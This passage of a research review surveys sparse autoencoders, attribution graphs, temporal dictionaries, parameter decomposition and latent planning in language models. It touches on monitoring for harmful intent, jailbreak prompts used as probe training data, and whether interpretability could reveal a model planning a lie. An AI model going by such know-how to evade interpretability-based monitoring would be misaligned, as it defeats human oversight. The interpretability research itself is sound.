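Engels and colleagues use "linear error" for the part of the error that the regression predicts and "nonlinear error" for the rest. Suppose a dictionary leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of that. The linear and nonlinear parts are then 10 per cent each. If a wider dictionary leaves 16 per cent unexplained and the nonlinear part is still 10 per cent, all of the improvement came from the linear part, which fell to 6 per cent.

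In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although there were too few SAEs to measure this well. Nonlinear error also fell when more latents could be active, so any lower limit on it depends on how sparse the dictionary has to be.

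The team ran three tests of whether the two parts really differ, one of which again used squared length. Suppose two perpendicular features, y₁ and y₂, have length one and have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present. The squared length of their sum is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present, and the dot product of the sum with the fixed vector 2y₁ + 3y₂ gives the same numbers. A linear probe can therefore predict squared length well when a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features. The probe's predictions were almost perfect for whole activations and clearly worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. The evidence is indirect, though, because a large component shared by all activations would also make their squared length close to a linear function.

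Next, the team trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one dictionary, chosen because the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. Both differences are modest but consistent with the length test.

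The last test measured how each part of the error affects the model's output. The team replaced activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions, then added back only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so nonlinear error matters to the output about as much as linear error of the same size. The linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would predict.

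Much of the nonlinear error could consist of the SAE's own mistakes, such as activating a latent too strongly, rather than variables that the model uses in some other code. Correcting those mistakes would also improve the model's predictions. To test whether the encoder was responsible, the team kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a greedy search, which should narrow the amortisation gap. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. So if the nonlinear error does consist of mistakes, the greedy search left most of them uncorrected.

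### Linear error without missing features

Linear error may not consist only of features that a larger dictionary would find. Engels and colleagues model the error as having three sources: features the dictionary has not learned, mistakes on features it has learned, and a dense component that is not a sparse sum of directions.

A linear map can perfectly predict the error an SAE makes on a dense component. Suppose part of the model's state contains no sparse features and varies freely in 500 dimensions, all perpendicular to the directions in the dictionary. The SAE reproduces none of this part, and a linear map that keeps those 500 dimensions and discards the others predicts the resulting error exactly. Missing features can also end up in the nonlinear error, because a linear map cannot fully separate them from learned features if their directions overlap.

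The team tested its method on artificial activations, made from an SAE's reconstructions with known amounts of noise. Noise in the activations represented a dense component, and its amount correlated at 0.98 with the method's estimate of that component. Noise in the reconstructions represented mistakes, and its amount correlated at 0.90 with the estimated nonlinear error. But the method failed on activations built from random directions, even without noise. Its estimates for real models therefore depend on the assumption that real features are arranged like SAE latents.

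Engels and colleagues extended the curves to dictionaries larger than anyone had trained and predicted that some linear error would always remain. If that error is dense, it is a structural limit at that sparsity and could include a dense plan. But the evidence is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues consider the origin of the apparent floor on the error unresolved. They note that curved representations alone do not prove that some error must remain.

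### Dictionaries for medical text

Some linear error comes from features that a general-purpose dictionary has no room for. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text. At every level of sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions less.

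The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the ear. The Gemma Scope latents that responded to medical text included some for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". The medical dictionaries' reconstruction error was smaller than Gemma Scope's, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, meaning that it could not be predicted linearly from the activation.

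With the right training text, a dictionary of ordinary size can thus recover much of what a general one misses, so this part of the loss is not structural. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn all the features a domain requires, but their results do not establish this, because some missing features may overlap with learned ones and so contribute to the nonlinear error. For deception, suitable training text would also be much harder to collect than exam questions.

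### Probes on 113 datasets

Comparisons with probes test whether a dictionary preserves particular properties. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest early comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the core results also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

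For each task, the team passed the last token's activation through an SAE. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods used the raw activations and included logistic regression, logistic regression on their principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

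With so many SAEs to choose from, some would beat the baselines by luck. The team therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, and tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on new test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

SAEs gave no meaningful average advantage when the training data were poor. The team had expected them to be more useful there, because a short list of meaningful latents might keep a classifier from learning noise. They tried training sets of as few as two examples and sets in which only 5 per cent of the examples belonged to one class. They also compared SAEs directly with logistic regression when up to half the labels were wrong.

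SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after the team translated the text into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase, so it represented something narrower than the concept of a living room. Another latent identified Italian places and people with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an analyst searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

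These results do not show how much information the dictionaries lost, because a probe restricted to 128 latents can also fail when the information is spread across more of them.

How well SAE probes appear to perform depends a lot on the baseline they are compared with. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, using each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent when they used only the last token. But the raw-activation probes still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 SAE studies by Lamsiyah,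 Danilov and colleagues (2026), notes that some other positive results also relied on last-token baselines. It cautions, however, that the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole disagreement to the baselines.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe a narrower test that is more directly relevant to safety. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined ordinary instructions with harmful requests, some of which included jailbreaks, additions meant to get round a model's refusal to help. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained.

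The researchers tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training data. They hoped that a probe trained on a few meaningful latents would not fit accidental patterns and would therefore do better than one trained on the whole activation.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations generalized better than probes on SAE latents, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latents could not fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

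The team also trained probes on the full reconstructions, which is a better test of whether information is lost. Their AUC was lower than that of probes on the activations by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With SAEs trained further on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. For familiar prompts, the dictionary had kept nearly everything the task needed but spread it across several latents. On unfamiliar prompts, it had also lost useful information, and a test restricted to familiar prompts would have missed almost all of this loss.

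### Why DeepMind changed course

Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritize fundamental SAE research. They still considered SAEs useful for some purposes, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability, and thought that the field had probably invested too much in them.

They were unsure why the SAE probes had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. Alternatively, the SAEs might have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. The dictionary might also have represented accidental patterns just as clearly as meaningful ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to pick the meaningful ones.

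Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations completely. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, probes on a few latents might not generalise better than ordinary probes, and that such a result would count against interpretability more broadly.

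The objection is fair for the probes on a few latents, but the result for full reconstructions shows that the SAEs discarded something relevant. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that the decision had never depended on this experiment alone. Other practical tests had failed, including attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Problems such as absorption and missing features had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovering new hypotheses. The team member argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were a large advance.

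### Retests in 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the gap but suggests that better methods can narrow it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which introduced the synthetic benchmark that Korznikov and colleagues used, also compares SAEs with probes. On the 4,096 most common features, linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The probes' scores show that the information is present and easy to read, and the target concepts are features by construction, so the gap cannot come from testing for a concept that the model does not have.

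*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeats the task from Kantamneni and colleagues with a method that searches for the best sparse code for each activation instead of using a one-step encoder. The search method beat a TopK SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It also beat probes on raw activations on six of the eight, though its average lead across all eight was only 0.2 points. Probes on SAE latents never beat probes on raw activations. A sparse code can therefore preserve about as much usable information as the activation itself, at least for these tasks, though all the test data resembled the training data.

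SAE latents have also done worse than raw activations at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B writes in. Steering with the difference between average raw activations scored 84.5, and the same method with SAE latents scored 42.3. But the two interventions acted on different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

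A linear probe can find only what someone has labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains the mixed record of SAEs. In the negative results, researchers had already chosen a concept to detect, steer towards or remove, and other methods are well suited to those tasks. They argue that SAEs have an advantage when the concept is unknown, because a dictionary provides a long but manageable list of candidates.

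Their main example is Movva and colleagues' study of what makes news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and people rated the hypotheses more helpful. Another study applied SAEs to the human preference data used to train chat models and found that people often favoured toxic responses. Researchers have also used SAE latents to find differences between versions of a model without specifying in advance which differences to look for.

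An unreliable latent can still help researchers make discoveries, because they can test what it suggests without the SAE. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, for example, they can label the headlines directly and check. Similarly, a latent for question marks helped the DeepMind team discover that only the harmless prompts in its data contained questions. But such discoveries can also be made without SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to trace a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI text to the punctuation at the end of the texts, then showed that they could also find it by checking which tokens in general text most activated an ordinary probe.

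Peng and colleagues make a good case for using SAEs to generate hypotheses, and they suggest using them to look for undesirable model behaviour. Such a search is most useful when it finds something, because researchers can then check the result, whereas finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no undesirable behaviour.

Marks sees more value in using latents when researchers know what they are looking for but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might report what it believes, or what it expects a person to believe. If the two agree in all the available data, a probe trained on that data cannot distinguish them. If the dictionary had a separate latent for each, an analyst could tell them apart without examples where they differ. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues used latents to remove gender from a classifier of people's professions without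 any gender labels. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. The approach fails if the dictionary merges the concepts that need separating into one latent.

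## Computation in attention, in weights and across many tokens

Even an SAE with a separate latent for every concept would record only the model's states, because its input doesn't include the weights and attention patterns that lead from one state to the next.

### Same latents, different attention

Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary has one latent for each direction. The first token activates a "name" latent at strength 1, and the second activates a "verb" latent at strength 1. An attention head then determines how much the second token attends to each of the two. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score for a token with activation x attending to a token with activation y is

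score = xᵀWy

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose that the only non-zero entry of W is a 4 that links "verb" in x to "name" in y. The first token then scores 4 and the second scores 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the second token gives 98 per cent of its attention to the first. If the 4 links "verb" to "verb" instead, the second token gives 98 per cent of its attention to itself.

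An SAE trained on the activations before the head returns the same latents in both cases. If the head copies what it reads, an SAE trained on the activations after it would receive (0.98, 1.02) for the second token in the first case and (0.02, 1.98) in the second. This later SAE can record the result of the attention, but not the reason for it. Another head might attend to the first token only because it comes first. On this text, that head could write the same vector as the head that attends to names, so no residual-stream SAE could distinguish the two heads. They would behave differently on a text that did not begin with a name.

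### Attribution graphs

Transcoders get closer to the model's operations because their latents stand in for an MLP's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used them to draw attribution graphs. Each graph shows which latents contributed to one output on one prompt, and by how much.

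The team first replaced the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction. When the transcoder had 10 million latents, the altered 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

To study a single prompt, the team then held the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original model, and added an error term at each layer and token to correct the transcoder's mistakes. The result reproduces the original output exactly. One latent's direct contribution to another is then its activity times a weight, even when the connection runs through attention heads. These weights hold only for that prompt. The contributions to a latent add up to its raw score.

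The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. Error nodes contribute to later latents but have no inputs, so an analyst who traces a path back to one can go no further. The team then removed the least influential nodes, which typically left a tenth of the nodes and reduced the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent.

The 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each connect to the output through latents for saying the word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the heads attend, which is fixed in the graph.

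In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the estimate is not a success rate for prompts in general.

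### Where the graphs fail

Holding attention patterns fixed can leave the most important step out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" token but does not show why the model attended to that token. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph leads from the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer but does not show how the model determined that B was correct.

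Reconstruction errors can also hide a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training, which makes the failure less likely to be structural. But unusual prompts are often the ones that matter for safety.

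The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can be important. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question it should have declined, an analyst has to find out why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. The team found these latents by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person, which requires some idea of what to compare.

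A cross-layer transcoder may also show fewer steps than the model takes. For an analogy about capital cities, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a path through seven successive latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced them with latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it misrepresents the process if the model strengthens the representation step by step.

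To check the graphs more broadly, the team changed activations in both the corrected replacement and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps are less trustworthy than short ones. Generalising from one prompt to another is also difficult. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve.

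### Attributing attention to pairs of latents

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation of attention scores. If x is a sum of latent directions dᵢ with activities aᵢ, and y is a sum of the same directions with activities bⱼ, the score becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

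Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of latents. In the two-token example, the pair "verb" and "name" contributes 4 and every other pair contributes 0, so we can now see that the attention comes from this pair.

An analyst also needs to know which heads carried information between two latents. The number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the latents, so Kamath and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew connections only between adjacent layers. They could then calculate how much each head contributed to a connection, but they gave up the linear paths through MLPs that transcoders provide.

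On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, attention worked in two stages. First, some heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", because latents for first names matched latents for titles that precede names. Later heads then attended from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", partly because they responded to any name and partly because they responded to names of aunts or uncles. When researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from the inputs these heads used to compute attention, Haiku began to predict generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

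Kamath and colleagues also had to intervene on many heads at once, about 3 to 10 per cent of them. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. An analyst who switched off one head and saw no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the head played no part.

The two-token example has a counterpart in a real model, Haiku, which answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The team expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear sign of this. In both cases, the latents that led to the answer received strong input from fairly generic noun latents on the word "banana", and the differences between these latents did not explain the different answers. The difference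 was in which heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it did not.

Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on arithmetic statements, such as the true 18 + 5 = 23 and the false 18 + 6 = 23. Haiku can therefore check a statement through its attention, and the latents represent the result only afterwards. A model might compare a planned lie with what its listener knows in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

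How Haiku answered the multiple-choice question also became clearer. Heads attended to option B because latents for a correct answer were active there, and moving those latents to another option changed Haiku's answer. It remained partly unknown how the model activated these latents, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

Explaining a token's score does not fully explain the attention pattern, because the softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 4 gets 98 per cent of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but 12 per cent if the other token scores 6. The method can list the contributions to every token's score, but it can't automatically identify which of them determined the pattern. The lists can also be very long, since two tokens with 100 active latents each have 10,000 pairs of latents for every head.

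A shorter list may be possible without a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares the statistics of queries and keys to find small subspaces in which a shared feature produces high attention.

### Why standard SAEs neglect slow changes

The activation at one token includes information that attention has brought there from earlier tokens, so an SAE could represent the topic of a conversation or an aim that lasts for several paragraphs. But its training loss adds up a separate error and penalty for each token. Shuffling the activations across the training data would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't reward the SAE for describing neighbouring tokens consistently.

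*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard loss assumes latent activity is independent across tokens and equally sparse throughout a text. Real activations fit this assumption poorly. In two language models, the number of dimensions in which activations varied rose steadily with position in the text. Combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance at the current token. Even 500 unrelated vectors would account for some of that variance, because they would span a sizeable part of a space with a few thousand dimensions.

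Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard SAEs, divides each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts the first part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes the rest. On ordinary web text, both this method and a BatchTopK SAE explained 79 per cent of the variance in activations from Gemma-2-2B.

To see which parts of the signal each method captured, Lubana and colleagues split activations into slowly and quickly changing halves with equal energy. They then compared the similarities between tokens in each half with those in each code, on a scale from 0 to 1:

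| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal method, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal method, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard SAEs thus captured some of the slow signal, but favoured the fast one. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event, while the SAE codes mostly were not. In tests on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, grouping words by their SAE codes suggested the misleading reading, in which "old" describes "man", while the predictable part led to the correct one.

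In another experiment, the team assigned familiar words to the nodes of a small graph and gave Gemma a long random walk between them, so the model could learn the graph's structure only from the prompt. The graph's layout appeared clearly in the predictable part but only partly in the SAE codes. When the team replaced the current node's representation with another node's, the model's next-word predictions changed as expected for four of nine nodes using the predictable part and for none using the SAE codes.

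Most of these comparisons measure how a code is organised, not whether it has lost information. A property spread across many latents might not show up in a similarity plot even though a probe could recover it. The predictable part is not sparse, which gives the new method one advantage in the comparison but also means that this part doesn't provide a short list of latents to label.

### A temporal penalty for the same kind of dictionary

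Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the ordinary one-token encoder and changed the training loss. They reserved 20 per cent of the latents for high-level information, and the new loss favours similar activity in these latents on adjacent tokens. It also favours different activity on unrelated texts, to keep the latents from becoming constant. The other 80 per cent are free of these constraints and can respond to individual words.

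The team trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 20 active. Probes on their latents were better than probes on standard SAE latents at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. On Gemma, the temporal SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one point less than a BatchTopK SAE.

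What counts as context depends on which tokens are compared during training. Comparing each token with a random recent one instead of its immediate neighbour raised accuracy at identifying the source question by 11 percentage points on Pythia, but lowered accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 10 points. A penalty on change could help a dictionary represent a lasting intention, but might make a sudden decision harder to find. Neither study tested intentions or plans.

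Dictionaries that encode one token at a time therefore don't have to favour fast signals. Once trained, Bhalla and colleagues' SAE still encodes each token separately, so the context it recovers must have been in the individual activations. Standard training had put too little pressure on SAEs to represent that context clearly.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It divides each weight matrix into simple pieces and looks for the few that the model needs on a given input. Braun and colleagues introduced an early version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less compute. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, and researchers applied the second to one layer of GPT-2 Small.

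Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model. They write each matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures an activation's component along one direction, v, and outputs that amount along another direction, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Adding the remainder Δ makes the sum equal the original matrix, and training keeps Δ small.

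A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token. Training rewards it for marking few pieces as necessary, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when the others are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. This is stricter than removing them all at once. For example, two pieces that cancel each other out both count as necessary, because removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not. Testing every combination is impossible, so training uses random ones and others chosen to change the output as much as possible.

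This requirement also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies. If a decomposition used ten copies and marked only one as necessary at a time, the test could switch the other nine back on, and their combined output would be far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

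The target model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use. An average token needed 205 of them. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. With all the pieces active but without Δ, the loss was 2.72, and with only the necessary pieces it was between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached a loss in that last range after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so the short descriptions leave out a good deal. The decomposition also withstood only mild attempts to find damaging combinations. After a 160-step search for one, the model's output had little resemblance to the original.

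The advantage is clearest in attention. One query piece and one key piece together made tokens attend to the tokens just before them, and both pieces had substantial weight in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

The 67-million-parameter model was the first complete language model this line of methods had decomposed. It is roughly 40 times smaller than Gemma-2-2B. How well the results carry over to models that can plan or deceive is unknown.

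### Which limits other decompositions share

SAEs miss attention patterns and weights because of their structure, but sparse decomposition in general does not have to. Pairs of latents can explain attention scores, and parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which are dictionaries that take in the whole context and learn a combination of the model's attention patterns for each latent. They can show where a latent's information came from, but they do not explain how the attention patterns arose, because they use the patterns from the model's own heads.

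Explanations built on SAE latents leave out whatever the SAE fails to capture. If the dictionary drops one side of a query-key match, the match ends up in the error terms. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem because the pieces and the remainder always add up to the full weights. It can still overlook a mechanism that the model never uses on the training text, since that mechanism could end up in the remainder or in pieces that the method marks as unnecessary. Training on more unusual inputs would help, as it would with an SAE.

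Every sparse method depends on the computation having a short description. Suppose an attention score of 4 comes from 400 pairs of latents that contribute 0.01 each. The list of pairs is complete, but no small part of it explains the score, and training a larger dictionary would not make the computation simpler. The same would be true of a decision that used thousands of pieces of the weights at once. This limit is inherent to all these methods, but whether it matters depends on how often models compute this way.

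A model can spread a piece of reasoning over hundreds of tokens, with only a few parts active at each. Sparsity doesn't prevent an analyst from following this reasoning, but the work grows quickly with the number of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of tokens between which an attention head could move information. With 100 active latents per token, that makes about 5 billion pairs of latents for each head. Automated searches could reduce the work, so this is a practical limit. For now, the attribution graphs that researchers have studied in detail mostly cover short prompts and one output token at a time.

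## Planning ahead: what circuit studies have found

Attribution graphs explain one output token at a time, which suits them to studying a simple kind of planning in which a model selects a word, then writes the words that lead up to it. The planned word appears in the text, so researchers can check whether they identified it correctly.

### What counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning, which is planning that a model does not write out, by what the model's representations cause. The definition has two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which a representation causes a particular word or concept to appear at least two tokens later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or concept.

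For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

A probe trained to predict a later word from a model's current activations can succeed even if the model isn't planning, although some earlier studies counted success as planning. For example, if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several future tokens, but the model needs only the last number to continue.

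Hanna and Ameisen tested the difference by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on Llama 3 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the output switched to that other animal less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually the animal did not change. The sentences also showed little preparation for a particular animal, since words like "small" and "curious" fit many animals.

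The replacement left the rest of the prompt intact, so a model could have recovered the original animal from that text. Even so, the information the probes detected had little effect on the outcome.

### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back through the attribution graph to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, latents for the sound of "grab it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" latents contributed to the final word. The researchers had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that both rhymed and made sense.

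The "rabbit" latents also affected the middle of the line by activating latents for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". These results satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the team inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. This measures how well Haiku follows an inserted plan, rather than how often it makes its own. The team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. The team suggests that the transcoder may lack latents for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan.

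The graphs cannot show which of these explanations is correct. A plan to use one ordinary word is about the easiest kind for a dictionary to capture, but even in this case, failing to find a plan did not settle whether the model had planned.

The labels do not identify these latents as plans either. The "green" latent is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. It acts as a plan when it is active on a line break and changing it there changes how the next line ends. An analyst who read only its label could easily misread it as a stray association.

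### One word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar mechanisms in five open Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The right article depends on a noun that the model has not written yet. About three-quarters of the 458 examples needed "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" examples right.

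Using a transcoder for each MLP layer, the team found latents for planned nouns, such as "accountant", that activated latents for writing "an". The team then set the planning latents to zero in examples that a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five in examples that the model had answered wrongly. When the right answer was "an", zeroing made it less likely and amplification made it much more likely. Amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed the task. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to write anyway, and amplifying random latents did not help.

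The "accountant" direction might directly promote "an" in the output. To rule this out, the team repeated the interventions while holding the other latents fixed. The effects became much weaker, so the planned noun influences the article largely through other latents.

Missing latents are hard to interpret. When a model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a subtraction. Latents for the planned number were common when the answer was 1 and less common when it was 2 or 3. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether the models represent small numbers in a special way or the transcoders miss the larger ones.

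In Spanish, the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the gender of the coming noun. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning latents for this task, and changing them had little effect. Yet the models usually chose "el" correctly, and larger models did better on "la". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may have so few planning latents because its Spanish is limited. The models may have chosen the right article by copying the gender of a noun in the description, such as "El animal marino" for an octopus ("el pulpo"). They may also have planned in a form that the transcoders do not capture.

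### Couplets with little preparation

Rhyming couplets require a model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had the Qwen-3 models complete them. The largest model in the circuit study produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time.

Unlike Haiku's graphs, its graphs show little sign of a plan when the model begins the second line. Near the end of that line, latents that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry cause attention heads to read from the end of the first line. Latents for the required sound then become active in the second line.

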